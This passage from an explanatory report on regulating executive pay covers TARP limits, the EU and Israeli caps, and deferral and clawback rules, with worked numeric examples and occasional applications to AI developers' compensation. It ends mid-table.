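According to SIGTARP, Feinberg's office set pay in three steps. It first set total pay, which was generally not to exceed the 50th percentile for similar jobs at similar companies. It then limited cash salary to $500,000 unless the company could show good cause for more. The rest came in two kinds of shares. Executives owned "stock salary" at once but could sell it only in three yearly instalments, usually starting two years later. Because it counted as salary, the one-third limit did not apply. Long-term restricted stock paid out only if the executive met performance targets and stayed for several years, and the company repaid its aid.

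For 2009 the office approved $9.5 million for Michael Carpenter, the new head of GMAC. He was to get $950,000 in cash, $5.4 million in stock salary and $3.1 million in restricted stock. The restricted stock was almost exactly a third of the total, the most the law allowed.

The Treasury Department's *The Special Master for TARP Executive Compensation Issues First Rulings* (October 2009) reports average cuts from 2008 levels of more than 90% in cash pay and more than 50% in total pay. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011) gives an average fall in total pay of 54.8%, with a range of 24.2% to 85.6%. Much of the fall in cash pay came from the law, since Congress had already banned cash bonuses for the employees covered. Some salaries rose. Feinberg's office raised the salaries of certain Citigroup employees, who had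 been earning about $200,000 plus large cash bonuses, because it feared they would leave.

### Was the result fair?

The cuts from 2008 levels were large, but the remaining pay was still far more than most taxpayers earned. Robert Benmosche, whom AIG hired as chief executive in 2009, had approval for $10.5 million a year from 2009 through 2011, including $3 million a year in cash. Across the seven companies, 49 people received packages of at least $5 million between 2009 and 2011.

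SIGTARP concluded that Feinberg could not rein in excessive pay because his most important goal was to get the companies to repay. This gave the companies leverage, and they warned him that good people would leave if he cut pay too deeply. Treasury officials also reminded him how much the companies owed. Feinberg said that AIG alone caused 80% of his headaches in 2009. Its managers wanted to be paid in cash because they thought AIG's shares were essentially worthless, and Treasury officials told him to be careful not to cause its collapse.

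The exceptions became more common under his successor, Patricia Geoghegan. In 2009, 10 of the 137 people (7%) whose pay the office controlled had cash salaries above $500,000. By 2012, 23 of 69 (33%) did. SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013) found that Geoghegan had approved all 18 raises that companies requested for 2012. One went to an employee of a mortgage subsidiary a few weeks before the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. About 63% of the pay packages were above the midpoint for comparable jobs.

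Geoghegan rejected the criticism, pointing out that average pay for AIG's top 25 was at the 48th percentile, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Exec bonuses under TARP take fire* (2013). A year earlier, Banker & Tradesman's *TARP Pay Czar Pressured On Executive Pay* reported that she had defended the office as effective at limiting pay while keeping the companies able to repay. The two sides were partly using different measures. Average pay at one company can be near the midpoint even if many packages across all three are above it. Targeting the middle of the market also means accepting whatever the market pays, which was a large part of what had made people angry.

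Feinberg also had to review what companies had paid their top people between receiving aid and the February 2009 law. The 179 companies he examined in detail had made $2.3 billion in payments, including $1.7 billion of kinds that the government later restricted (*Final Report of Special Master Kenneth R. Feinberg*, 2010). He ruled that none of the payments were contrary to the public interest. They had been legal at the time, and more than 90% of the $1.7 billion came from companies that had since repaid in full or had restructured their top executives' pay under his supervision. His ruling meant that, under the law, he could not ask for the money back. The Congressional Oversight Panel worried that the public would think the government had condoned the payments.

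The pay limits reduced an unfairness, but mostly for a small number of people and while their companies owed money. They did not recover pay that executives had received before the law changed.

### Repaying early to escape the limits

In December 2009, Bank of America and Citigroup repaid the aid that had put their pay under Feinberg's oversight. A former Bank of America executive told SIGTARP that the bank had done everything possible to escape the pay rules. Citigroup's chief executive said that escaping them was one reason for leaving the aid program. Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures US bank deposits, feared that Citigroup's request to end a government guarantee on its assets was "all about compensation".

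Pay rose quickly once the limits ended. While they applied, Feinberg had approved $19.3 million of long-term restricted stock for the whole top group at Bank of America. After they ended, just four of the bank's executives received long-term awards worth $35.7 million.

Evidence from a larger number of banks supports this. Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu found in *Escaping TARP* (2012) that banks that had paid their chief executives more in 2008 were more likely to repay early. Stronger banks and those that raised private capital were also more likely to repay early, so pay was only part of the reason. Other researchers examined why banks accepted or declined the money. Dinara Bayazitova and Anil Shivdasani found in *Assessing TARP* (2012) that stronger banks tended to opt out, and that concern about pay limits seems to have played some part. Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch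 also concluded in a 2012 study that the restrictions discouraged banks from joining.

Highly paid bankers often work at large, profitable banks that need less help, and statistical controls can't fully separate the effect of pay from the effects of size and profitability. But the executives' own statements strongly suggest that pay played some part.

It is less clear whether early repayment was bad. Taxpayers got their money back sooner, which was what Congress and the Treasury most wanted. But the aid was there to absorb losses, so a bank that repaid before it was ready, in order to pay bonuses again, left its depositors and the deposit insurer with less protection. That worry largely disappears if the bank replaced the aid with private capital. Regulators could have insisted on replacement capital in every case, but Congress had told the Treasury not to make it a condition of repayment.

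### Did executives leave?

The companies' main warning was that pay limits would drive away the people they needed to recover and repay the government. Feinberg responded that of the 104 people whose pay he had set for 2009 at the five companies still under his control, 88 (85%) were still there in 2010. In his final report, he advised his successor to be sceptical of claims that restructuring pay would cause an exodus.

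SIGTARP thought the figure meant little because it excluded Bank of America and Citigroup, as well as everyone who had left before the first rulings in October 2009. Groups of 25 at the seven firms would have totaled 175 people, but only 137 remained by then, including 13 each at AIG and Bank of America. Five of the 13 at AIG then left.

Some of the departures had causes other than pay. These companies had nearly collapsed, some were replacing their leaders, and Chrysler Financial was winding down. The limits may also have done damage that doesn't show up in a count of departures. A General Motors executive said some candidates for finance chief would not interview because of the pay rules, and Benmosche complained that a company could lose people's "hearts and minds" even if they stayed in their jobs.

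Some turnover may even have been useful. Feinberg worried that a majority of the top 25 at Ally had been part of the problem that led to its rescue. The predicted mass exodus doesn't seem to have happened after the rulings. By 2012, all seven companies had repaid or were on the way out of the programme. The pay limits evidently did not prevent this, but it would be wrong to credit them for it, because markets recovered and the government had provided hundreds of billions of dollars.

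### Did the limits reduce risk-taking?

The February 2009 law required pay limits that would remove incentives for "unnecessary and excessive risks that threaten the value" of the rescued company. Feinberg tried to do this mainly by replacing cash with shares that executives had to hold for years.

Paying executives in shares may have been the wrong remedy for a company close to failure. The Congressional Oversight Panel pointed out that when a distressed firm's share price is very low, an executive paid in its shares can lose little more but gain a great deal. Jensen and Meckling's logic from the previous section shows why. Suppose a rescued firm owes 100 and is worth 101 on average. Under a steady plan, it will end up worth either 99 or 103 with equal probability, so its shares will be worth 0 or 3, an average of 1.5. Under a risky plan, it will end up worth either 61 or 141 with equal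 probability, so its shares will be worth 0 or 41, an average of 20.5. The risky plan makes the executive's shares almost 14 times as valuable, although the firm's average value is the same.

If the firm were worth 201 on average, with the same swings, its shares would be worth 101 on average under either plan. Paying people in shares therefore gives them a much stronger reason to gamble at a firm that has just needed a rescue than at a healthy one.

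The restricted stock paid out only after the company had repaid the government. This gave executives good reason to be careful if their company was on course to repay, but if repayment looked unlikely, they would get nothing from the award unless the company's fortunes improved dramatically. Companies were reluctant to use the stock because some doubted they would ever leave the programme. By 2012 Geoghegan used it in only about half of the packages and had dropped it for the chief executives of AIG, General Motors and Ally.

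It is harder to judge how the pay limits affected the risks banks actually took. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), by Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura, studied banks that applied for TARP money and found that those that received it went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities, even though their official capital ratios improved. So the pay rules did not prevent banks from taking more risk after a rescue. But the rules took effect alongside the aid, and a rescue can itself encourage risk by leading banks to expect another. The study therefore does not show whether the banks would have taken more or less risk without the limits.

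### Germany's fixed limit and the 2020 airline rescue

Germany set a simpler limit. When its bank rescue fund, SoFFin, began providing capital in October 2008, the government treated pay above €500,000 a year for the heads of supported banks as inappropriate in principle. Commerzbank took about €18 billion and limited the pay of its chief executive, Martin Blessing, to €500,000 a year.

A fixed pay limit is easy for the public to understand and hard for a company to negotiate upwards, but it gives highly paid executives a strong reason to avoid the fund. Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, earned about €14 million in 2007, so the limit would have cut his pay by more than 95%. He said in 2008 that he would be ashamed to take state money, and his bank took no capital from the fund. His remark suggests that embarrassment alone might have deterred him, and the bank may not have needed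 the money, so we can't tell from this case how much the pay limit mattered.

In March 2020 the US Congress used a milder approach in the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law. The limits applied to airlines and certain other companies that took government loans or payroll support. Anyone who had earned more than $425,000 in 2019 could not earn more than that year's amount in any later 12-month period while the limits lasted. For people who had earned more than $3 million, the maximum was $3 million plus half of everything above it. An airline chief who had made $11 million could thus receive $7 million:

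$$3 + 0.5 \times (11 - 3) = 7.$$

Shares and bonuses counted towards total pay, but the law didn't restrict how much of the total came in each form. For the loans, the limits lasted until a year after repayment, so a company couldn't end them immediately by repaying the money, as Bank of America and Citigroup had done.

Airline executives hadn't caused the pandemic, so there was little case for using pay limits to correct past risk-taking. The limits were meant to be fair and to keep public money from going to top executives. Delta and Southwest accepted payroll support but turned down the separate loans, and Boeing raised $25 billion from private investors instead of seeking federal aid. It is unclear whether the pay limits influenced any of these decisions, because the loans also had other unwelcome terms, such as giving the government a claim on the company's shares, and private financing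 was becoming easier to get.

### Limits that arrive after the gamble

By the time a government rescues a company, its executives have already taken the risks that brought it down, so a pay limit that nobody expected can't have influenced those risks. It can only affect later decisions, which different people may be making. AIG, General Motors and Chrysler all had new chief executives by the time Feinberg set their pay, so the limits cut the pay of people hired to clean up. Congress had also exempted contracts signed before the law, which spared some of the pay promised before the rescue. In 2010, 18 of AIG's top employees were due to receive about $36 million in retention awards and other payments under old agreements.

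A limit could discourage gambling if executives saw it coming. Suppose an executive earns $10 million a year. A gamble would add $1 million to this year's pay, but raise the chance that her company needs a rescue by one percentage point. She is certain that a rescue would halve her pay for three years, which would cost her $15 million. Her expected loss from the limit is

$$0.01 \times 15 = 0.15,$$

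or $150,000. She still comes out $850,000 ahead. The gamble would have to raise the chance of a rescue by almost seven percentage points before the threat outweighed the bonus. If she also thinks there is only an even chance that the government would impose the limit, and an even chance that she would still work there, the expected loss falls to $37,500.

A chief executive's possible losses on her shares should worry her more than a temporary pay cut. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that bank chiefs lost an average of $31.5 million each on their own shares in the crisis. If the risk of losing that much did not make them careful enough, a temporary pay cut probably would not have either.

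In his final report, Feinberg urged companies to give the threat more force by adopting a "brake" policy while they were healthy. If a crisis later threatened a company's survival, its pay committee could reduce or cancel pay already promised to executives, regardless of their contracts. This is a form of malus, and executives would know about it before they took risks. But the policy was voluntary, and it relied on directors to use it against their colleagues.

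Harsher limits also make companies more reluctant to ask for help, because the executives who decide whether to accept a rescue would be paid less if they did. A government could avoid this by forcing a failing company to accept a rescue, or by limiting its executives' pay whether or not the company accepts one. Executives could then no longer protect their pay by refusing help that depositors or customers need.

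Pay limits tied to rescues fit AI developers even less well. Their executives have little reason to expect a rescue, especially since members of Congress introduced resolutions in 2026 against bailing out AI companies. A model could also do great harm to outsiders while its developer remained profitable, in which case the developer would not need public money and the pay limit would never take effect.

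## Did general caps on bankers' pay make banks safer?

Pay limits at rescued firms come too late to influence the risk-taking that made the rescue necessary. Starting in 2014, the European Union tried to act earlier by limiting bonuses at all its banks, including healthy ones, to a multiple of fixed pay. Banks complied largely by raising fixed pay, and there is no good evidence that they became safer. By some measures, the banks that had to change most did worse than the others. Britain abolished its version of the cap in October 2023. In 2016 Israel chose a tougher rule that limited total pay at banks and insurers. Pay fell there, apparently with no drop in risk-taking.

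### A limit on the ratio

The European Parliament voted for the bonus cap in April 2013, and it became binding in January 2014. A banker's variable pay could not exceed 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if the bank's shareholders agreed. The cap covered senior managers and other "material risk-takers", such as traders, whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risk. EU banking groups also had to apply it at their subsidiaries outside the EU. Banks could go somewhat above 200% because the rules let them count some variable pay at a discount if they deferred it for at least five years.

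The cap did not limit total pay, because banks could still set salaries as high as they liked. Britain, which had opposed the cap, challenged it in the EU's highest court. In November 2014 an Advocate General, a legal adviser to the court, recommended rejecting the challenge, noting that the rule did not fix the level of bankers' pay. Britain then dropped the case.

Suppose a banker has a salary of €1 million and a bonus of up to €5 million, and in an average year she gets half the maximum bonus. She expects €3.5 million a year. Under a 200% cap, the bank can offer her the same expected pay with a salary of €1.75 million and a bonus of up to €3.5 million:

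$$1.75 + 0.5 \times 3.5 = 3.5.$$

The banker now earns €5.25 million instead of €6 million in her best possible year, and €1.75 million instead of €1 million in her worst. Economists disagreed about whether a change like this would make her more careful.

### Why a cap might help, and why it might not

The best theoretical case for a cap starts from the expectation that governments will rescue banks. In the earlier example of the indebted firm, lenders who expected the owner to gamble would pay only 50 for a promise of 80. If lenders expected the government to cover any shortfall, they would pay the full 80 whatever the owner did, and taxpayers would bear the cost of the gamble.

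Hakenes and Schnabel (2014), in *Bank Bonuses and Bailouts*, modelled how the expectation of a government rescue affects bonuses. When the main problem is risk-shifting, shareholders who expect a rescue offer bonuses that rise more steeply with profits, and managers take even more risk. When the main problem is getting managers to work hard, the expectation of a rescue makes bonuses flatter, and effort falls. If a bank has both problems, a large enough increase in the expected chance of a rescue makes it worthwhile for the government to cap bonuses. Making managers more liable for losses can be counterproductive in the model.

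Whether the model justifies a cap depends on how strongly people expect a rescue, which a regulator can't observe directly. The model also assumes that a cap weakens the reward for gambling, but banks can partly undo that effect by making the remaining bonus rise steeply over a narrow range of results.

*Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union* (Murphy, 2013) predicted that the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses would do more harm than good. Murphy expected the cap to raise fixed pay significantly, weaken incentives to create value and strengthen incentives to take excessive risks. He also expected it to make EU banks less competitive and lower the quality of their investment bankers.

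The banker in the example shows why higher fixed pay could be a problem. If her bank has a terrible year and pays no bonuses, it owes her €1.75 million instead of €1 million. A bank with thousands of such contracts has less room to cut costs when it needs to save money. Her bank can also cancel less of her pay if her trades later go wrong. And because her higher salary protects her better against a bad result, she may be more willing to take risks.

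On the other hand, the banker gains less from a spectacular year than she used to. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, because that depends on how much she fears a loss and how her bonus rises with profits.

### What happened in the laboratory

In *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (2018), Harris, Mercieca and colleagues at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics asked volunteers to make investment choices under different bonus schemes. The volunteers took more risk when their bonus rose in proportion to investment gains and they faced no penalty for losses. A bonus cap and malus each reduced risk-taking.

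But the cap's effect weakened or disappeared when people had to hit a high performance target to get any bonus. An example with invented numbers shows why. A steady investment always gains 50. A risky one has an equal chance of gaining 120 or losing 40, so it gains 40 on average and is worse for the bank.

| Bonus scheme | Average bonus from the steady investment | Average bonus from the risky investment | Better choice for the banker |
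| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of any gain | 5 | 6 | Risky |
| 10% of any gain, up to a maximum of 5 | 5 | 2.5 | Steady |
| The same maximum, but nothing unless the gain reaches 100 | 0 | 2.5 | Risky |

The cap works in the second row because the steady investment already earns the largest possible bonus. In the third row, the steady investment can't reach the target, so gambling is the only way to earn a bonus. Bank bonuses usually depend on targets, so the third row is more realistic.

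A follow-up experiment by Harris, Tanaka and Soane with 253 participants tested bonuses that depended on doing better than colleagues. These bonuses made people take more risk and significantly weakened the effect of the cap. People took less risk when they could get a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. The finding about competition between colleagues matters for AI developers because their share prices depend partly on whether their models are better than their rivals'.

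In a 2019 summary of the first experiment, Harris and colleagues also reported some evidence that people with capped bonuses put less effort into searching for good projects. If a cap led real bankers to screen projects less carefully, it could make a bank riskier.

The participants in the follow-up experiment were university students, according to a news report by Huw Jones. They had no careers or reputations at stake. They also couldn't negotiate a higher salary to make up for a smaller bonus, which matters because real bankers did get higher salaries.

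### What banks did with pay

The most detailed evidence comes from *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, a 2018 working paper by Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, revised in 2020. They collected pay data on executives at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. Most pay studies use the bonuses executives received, but this one also uses the largest bonus each contract allowed, which is the amount the cap restricts.

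In 2013, 24 executives at nine of the banks had contracts that allowed bonuses above 200% of fixed pay, in some cases around 700%. The researchers compared them with executives whose contracts already complied. The table gives average yearly pay in millions of euros.

| | Contracts above the cap, 2010–2013 | Contracts above the cap, 2014–2016 | Other executives, 2010–2013 | Other executives, 2014–2016 |
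| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed pay | 1.56 | 2.44 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Variable pay awarded | 2.49 | 1.70 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Fixed and variable pay together | 4.05 | 4.14 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| Largest possible variable pay | 6.77 | 4.38 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Executives who had been above the cap lost about €0.8 million a year in bonuses and gained about €0.9 million in fixed pay. Colonnello and colleagues also estimated each executive's expected pay, allowing for the chance of missing targets, and found no statistically significant change. Their estimates are imprecise, so some executives may have taken a moderate cut in expected pay. An executive who dislikes uncertainty might still prefer the new contract, because much more of the pay is guaranteed.

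Staff at the Bank of England found much the same below board level. According to Fortune (2022), they studied pay at six large UK banks and concluded that the cap had moved pay from bonuses into salaries without reducing the total. *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, adds that total pay grew about as fast for people restricted by the cap as for their colleagues. Only about 4% of the risk-takers who got a bonus in a given year were close to the 200% limit. This could mean that the cap affected few people, or that banks had already raised salaries enough to keep most people well below it.

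The highest-paid bankers' pay shifted quickly towards fixed pay, according to figures from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU. For those earning at least €1 million a year, average variable pay fell from 317% of fixed pay in 2013 to 127% in 2014, so fixed pay rose from about 24% of their total pay to about 44%. The number of bankers earning that much grew by more than a fifth, partly because the pound rose against the euro, which lifted more London bankers' pay above €1 million.

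### Role-based allowances

Some of the new fixed pay came as role-based allowances, payments attached to a job rather than to results. HSBC gave its chief executive, Stuart Gulliver, an allowance of £1.7 million a year in shares from 2014, on top of a salary of £1.25 million. The allowance also allowed a larger bonus. A cap of 200% of fixed pay would have limited his bonus to £2.5 million on the salary alone, but to £5.9 million if the allowance counted as fixed pay.

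Banks liked the allowances because they were easier to reduce than salaries, and the EBA objected to them for the same reason. In October 2014 it concluded that most of the allowances it had examined were not fixed pay, because banks could change or withdraw them at their discretion. It said that fixed pay must also be permanent, set in advance and transparent to staff. National regulators had until the end of 2014 to make banks comply.

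Banks could keep the allowances if they rewrote the terms to make them permanent, and many did. The EBA had closed a loophole but partly undermined the cap's original purpose, because banks could no longer cut these allowances after heavy losses. The allowances were still common enough in 2023 that one respondent to a British consultation asked regulators to stop banks from using them.

### Did bankers leave?

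Banks had warned that the cap would drive away their best people. Yearly turnover did rise among the executives whose contracts had exceeded the cap, from 3% before it to 19% afterwards, while turnover among the other executives rose from 8% to 11%. But the groups were small, and the first increase represents roughly two departures before the cap and 11 after it.

Colonnello and colleagues found that the increase in departures came mainly from chief executives at banks that were performing badly. Experienced and highly paid executives were not significantly more likely to leave than others. Of the 101 people whose departures the researchers traced across their sample, only 27% are known to have taken another executive job within about a year, although many others left no public record of what they did next. This looks more like boards firing weak chief executives than like talented people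 leaving for better pay. Boards may have relied more on dismissal because they could no longer punish poor results by cutting large bonuses, but the evidence for this is weak.

### Did the cap reduce risk?

Colonnello and colleagues found no sign that the cap made banks safer. If it had, the nine banks that had to change their executives' contracts should have become safer compared with the others, but several measures pointed to more risk.

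One measure of risk was the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a bank failing to repay its debts. The price rose more at banks whose executives had been further above the cap. Where the average contract limit was higher by one year's fixed pay, the swap price was about 36% higher, relative to other banks in the same country. The banks that had been further above the cap also became more exposed to a market crash by two measures. But there was no significant change in the swings in their share prices or in a measure of how much each bank contributes to risk in the whole financial system.

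"Riskier" here partly means that the nine affected banks improved less than the others. The share-price loss that the model predicted for them in a market crash fell from 54.8% before the cap to 49.2% afterwards, while the predicted loss for the other banks fell from 53.5% to 46.2%. Both groups were recovering from the European debt crisis.

That could have happened for reasons unrelated to pay. The nine were mostly large international banks, many of them British, and new capital rules arrived in the same package of laws as the bonus cap. The results were broadly similar when the researchers left out British banks, allowed for changes in banks' capital, or used large US banks as the comparison. The evidence on exposure to a crash was weaker when they left out banks that governments had rescued.

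The findings also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier draft by Colonnello and colleagues reported that the affected banks' returns had worsened relative to their risk, but the 2020 version found no significant change in that measure. The journal version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023), called its evidence "only suggestive" and reported finding no reduction in risk-taking. That more cautious conclusion seems right. The study gives little reason to believe that the cap made banks safer, but it doesn't establish that the cap made them more dangerous.

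It is also unclear why the cap would have increased risk. The researchers found no clear evidence of more bad loans, which might have suggested that bankers were working less carefully, or of a heavier burden of fixed costs. The remaining explanation is that higher salaries made executives bolder by protecting them from the consequences of a bad result. The main evidence for this is that executives' pay became safer after the cap, but that was bound to happen once banks raised salaries.

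None of this covers traders and other risk-takers below the board, because banks don't publish what each of them is paid. According to Bank Underground, as of early 2023 no study of real banks had clearly identified how the cap affected the risks these people took.

### Britain's repeal

Britain kept the cap when it left the EU and then abolished it from 31 October 2023. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, gave reasons close to Murphy's. It thought the cap had pushed up salaries and allowances, which a bank can't recover if the banker's decisions turn out badly and can't easily reduce in a downturn. The Financial Conduct Authority, which made the change jointly with the PRA, wrote in *PS23/15* (2023) that it wanted more of bankers' pay to come under rules that shape incentives. Those rules remained in force, so banks still had to defer a large part of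 each bonus, pay at least half of it in shares or similar instruments, and be able to cut the bonus or take it back.

Competitiveness was also a reason for the repeal. Parliament had recently given both regulators a duty to support Britain's growth and international competitiveness, and the regulators noted that most financial centres outside the EU had no such cap. The banks that compete for staff in those centres stood to gain from the repeal, and most of the 12 responses to the consultation welcomed it.

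Several banks soon made use of the change. According to press reports in 2024, Goldman Sachs raised its bonus limit for top London staff to 25 times fixed pay, while JPMorgan and Barclays raised theirs to ten times. In 2025 Barclays roughly halved its chief executive's fixed pay, to about £1.6 million, and raised his maximum annual pay to about £14 million. HSBC abolished its chief executive's fixed allowance and raised his maximum to about £15 million.

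These changes support the view that the cap had been holding fixed pay up, since two large banks cut it for their chief executives once they could. They also suggest that the cap had restrained the largest possible pay packages. But they show what a few banks now allow, which may differ from what banks typically pay. No published study yet seems to show whether British banks have taken more or less risk since the repeal. EU banks, which still have the cap, would be a natural comparison, but Britain also shortened the deferral of senior bankers' bonuses in October 2025, so the effects of the two changes will be hard to separate.

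### Israel's limit on total pay

Israel's parliament passed a law in March 2016 that limited the total pay of senior executives at banks, insurers and other financial companies. The maximum was 35 times the pay of the company's lowest-paid worker, or about $655,000 a year, according to The Forward's *Will Pay Limits for Israeli Bankers Spark Mass Exodus?*. Unlike the EU's cap, it did not let companies replace a lost bonus with a higher salary. The governor of Israel's central bank, Karnit Flug, said she hoped the law would not lead key people at the banks to retire early all at once.

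Investors seem to have liked the law. *Do Executive Compensation Contracts Maximize Firm Value?* (Abudy, Amiram and colleagues, 2020) studied share prices around its approval, which was quick and unexpected. Shares rose by more than market movements would explain, mostly at companies that had been paying above the limit. They should have fallen if investors had expected the limit to drive away valuable managers. The gains were larger at companies with weak corporate governance and smaller at those that paid executives more in equity.

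This suggests that some companies had been paying executives more than they were worth to shareholders. But a gain for shareholders doesn't mean the banks became safer for their depositors.

A 2024 Bank of Israel paper, *Effectiveness of executive compensation cap law*, compares companies under the limit with financial companies that the law did not cover. Executive pay fell significantly after the law passed, and a smaller share of it was variable. More executives left. Company performance did not suffer, but risk-taking did not fall.

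If performance held up despite the departures, the companies apparently found adequate replacements, or the people who left had contributed less than their pay implied. Some costs may take longer to appear or may affect staff below the executive level. Hanan Friedman, the chief executive of Bank Leumi, called the law "bad and harmful" and said it was already hard to recruit people in various professions, according to the Israeli business site CTech. He said many banks had moved technology work to subsidiaries where the limit does not apply. Friedman has a personal interest, since his bank had just dropped a plan to pay him partly in options after the Bank of Israel opposed it, but others could check his claim about the subsidiaries.

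### What each kind of cap would do to an equity package

A cap on the bonus ratio mostly changes how certain a person's pay is, while a cap on total pay changes the amount. Total pay can be much larger than the fixed part. In 2025, Dario Amodei received a salary of about $0.65 million from Anthropic and equity worth about $13.3 million when the company granted it, or 20 times his salary.

Suppose a law had counted the equity as variable pay and limited it to 200% of fixed pay. Anthropic could have kept his total pay the same with a salary of about $4.65 million and equity worth $9.3 million. That would have multiplied his salary by seven but cut his equity grant by only 30%. At the price of the public offering, the smaller grant would still have been worth about $155 million, compared with $222 million for the actual grant. The EU's method limits equity by its value when it is awarded, so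 it does little to restrain gains at a company whose share price is rising fast.

Israel's limit of about $655,000 is almost exactly Amodei's salary. If it had applied to him and counted equity, it would have ruled out nearly the whole grant. It would also have given Anthropic a strong reason to employ its best-paid people through a company the law did not cover.

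## Do deferred pay, clawbacks and debt-like pay reduce risk-taking?

When Britain abolished its bonus cap in 2023, it kept the rules that make bankers wait for part of their bonuses and let banks take bonuses back. These rules change how much a banker can lose if a risky decision later turns out badly, without limiting the size of the bonus.

The evidence for this approach is somewhat better than for caps. US banks that owed their chief executives large pensions and deferred pay did better in the 2008 crisis. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, banks were safer when managers or shareholders were personally liable for more of a failed bank's debts. But a bank can offset a deferral rule by changing the rest of the pay contract, and boards and governments have rarely recovered much money after a disaster.

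### What a regulator has to decide

A deferral rule sets what share of a bonus a company must hold back and for how long. British banks, for example, must defer 40% to 60% of a senior banker's bonus. The wait should be long enough for a bad decision to come to light. Until the bonus is paid, the company can cancel it, which is called malus. Once it is paid, the company has to use clawback, but the executive may have spent the money and can fight the claim in court. Malus therefore matters more in practice, as Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) note in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*.

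A regulator also has to decide what triggers a clawback, who makes the decision, and whether anyone must prove fault. A company can apply a no-fault rule quickly, but it may take money from people who did nothing wrong. Requiring proof of fault is fairer but can take years. The table gives the main British and American rules. *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026) and *Recoupment Under Dodd-Frank* (Mitts, 2012) describe the American rules in detail.

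| Rule | What the executive can lose | Trigger | Who decides | Is fault needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British malus | Deferred bonus not yet paid | Misconduct or serious error, a sharp fall in results, or a failure of risk management | The bank | Not always |
| British clawback | Bonuses already paid, for at least seven years after the award | Misconduct or serious error, or a failure of risk management | The bank | The bank weighs each person's responsibility |
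| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | One year of bonuses, equity pay and profits on share sales | Corrected accounts, after misconduct | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes, but it can be someone else's |
| SEC Rule 10D-1 (US, 2022) | The excess part of three years' incentive pay | Corrected accounts | Automatic; the company must act | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act, Title II (US, 2010) | Two years' pay | The government liquidates a failing financial company | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), through a lawsuit | Negligence, which the FDIC presumes for top executives |

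### Why a bank can undo a deferral rule

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that shareholders write bankers' contracts, so they can respond to a rule that defers pay by changing any terms the rule leaves free. Regulators usually reason that bankers will think further ahead if their pay arrives later. But if shareholders wanted a manager to neglect risk because they expected the government to cover the losses, they will still want that after the rule takes effect.

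In the model, a manager chooses once how much effort to put into managing risk. More effort makes the bank less likely to fail in every later year. Nobody else can see her effort, and shareholders learn about it only gradually, as the bank keeps surviving. They motivate her with a bonus paid only if the bank survives until a certain date. Survival to a later date is better evidence that she was careful, but she is impatient, so a later bonus is worth less to her.

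In an example with invented numbers, the manager would need £80,000 to make up for the effort of being careful, and a rival would give her a package worth £776,000.

| | Bonus paid after three years | Bonus paid after seven years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the bank survives if she is careful | 97% | 94% |
| Chance that it survives if she is careless | 87% | 74% |
| Value to her today of each £1 of bonus | £0.80 | £0.60 |
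| Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile | £1,000,000 | £667,000 |
| Value of that bonus to her today | £776,000 | £376,000 |
| Salary needed to match the rival | £0 | £400,000 |
| Average cost to the bank | £970,000 | £1,027,000 |

With a three-year wait, being careful raises her chance of getting the bonus by ten percentage points. A bonus of £1 million is just enough, because

$$0.10 \times 0.80 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000.$$

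Now suppose a regulator requires a seven-year wait. The bank can cut the bonus to £667,000 and add a salary of £400,000. The manager is exactly as careful as before, and the bank pays about £57,000 more.

Hoffmann and colleagues treat that extra cost as a tax on the level of care that shareholders choose to pay for. The rule makes the bank safer only if it taxes low care more heavily than high care.

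That happens when the manager has good offers elsewhere and the required wait is only slightly longer than the bank would have chosen. Her total pay has to match her other offers, so the bank can get more care only by making her wait longer for the same money. A contract that gets more care from her would therefore already meet the rule, while the old contract now costs more, so shareholders switch to the one that gets more care.

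If she has no good offers elsewhere, the bank can also get her to be more careful by raising her bonus, and the rule could make the bank safer or riskier. Which one happens depends on how quickly the bank's survival reveals her effort, and on whether her effort becomes clear faster when she is more careful.

In the model, a very long deferral always leads to less care. Shareholders must pay a bigger bonus to get more care, and a bigger bonus costs more to defer, so beyond some length of deferral they save money by accepting less care.

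A clawback rule for bonuses has no effect in the model, because shareholders already pay the bonus only if the bank survives until the payment date. They can also still move pay into salary. A clawback that covered salaries too would prevent this and in effect set a minimum level of care. Martin Wheatley, who ran Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) until 2015, considered extending clawback in this way.

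Regulators cannot observe when a deferral period becomes too long. According to the model, one warning sign is that fixed pay rises in response to the rule. In Britain, such a rise is hard to attribute to deferral because the bonus cap was pushing up fixed pay at the same time. But the Bank of England's study of six large UK banks also found some evidence that deferral raised bankers' total pay, according to Bank Underground, as we would expect if bankers wanted compensation for waiting.

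In the model, deferral also works best as a supplement to other rules. On its own, it can produce the best achievable result only if shareholders' interests are already fairly close to society's, for example because strict capital rules make them bear more of the losses from a failure. AI developers compete hard for staff, which favours a moderate deferral rule, but they have no equivalent of bank capital rules.

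### Making the executive a lender

Debt-like pay works more directly, by making an executive one of the firm's lenders, which gives them a reason to protect the other lenders. The indebted firm from the earlier example owes 80 and can choose a steady project, a risky one with the same average value, or a risky one that wastes money. The table shows what a manager would earn on average.

| What the manager holds | Steady | Risky | Risky and wasteful |
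| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the shares | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
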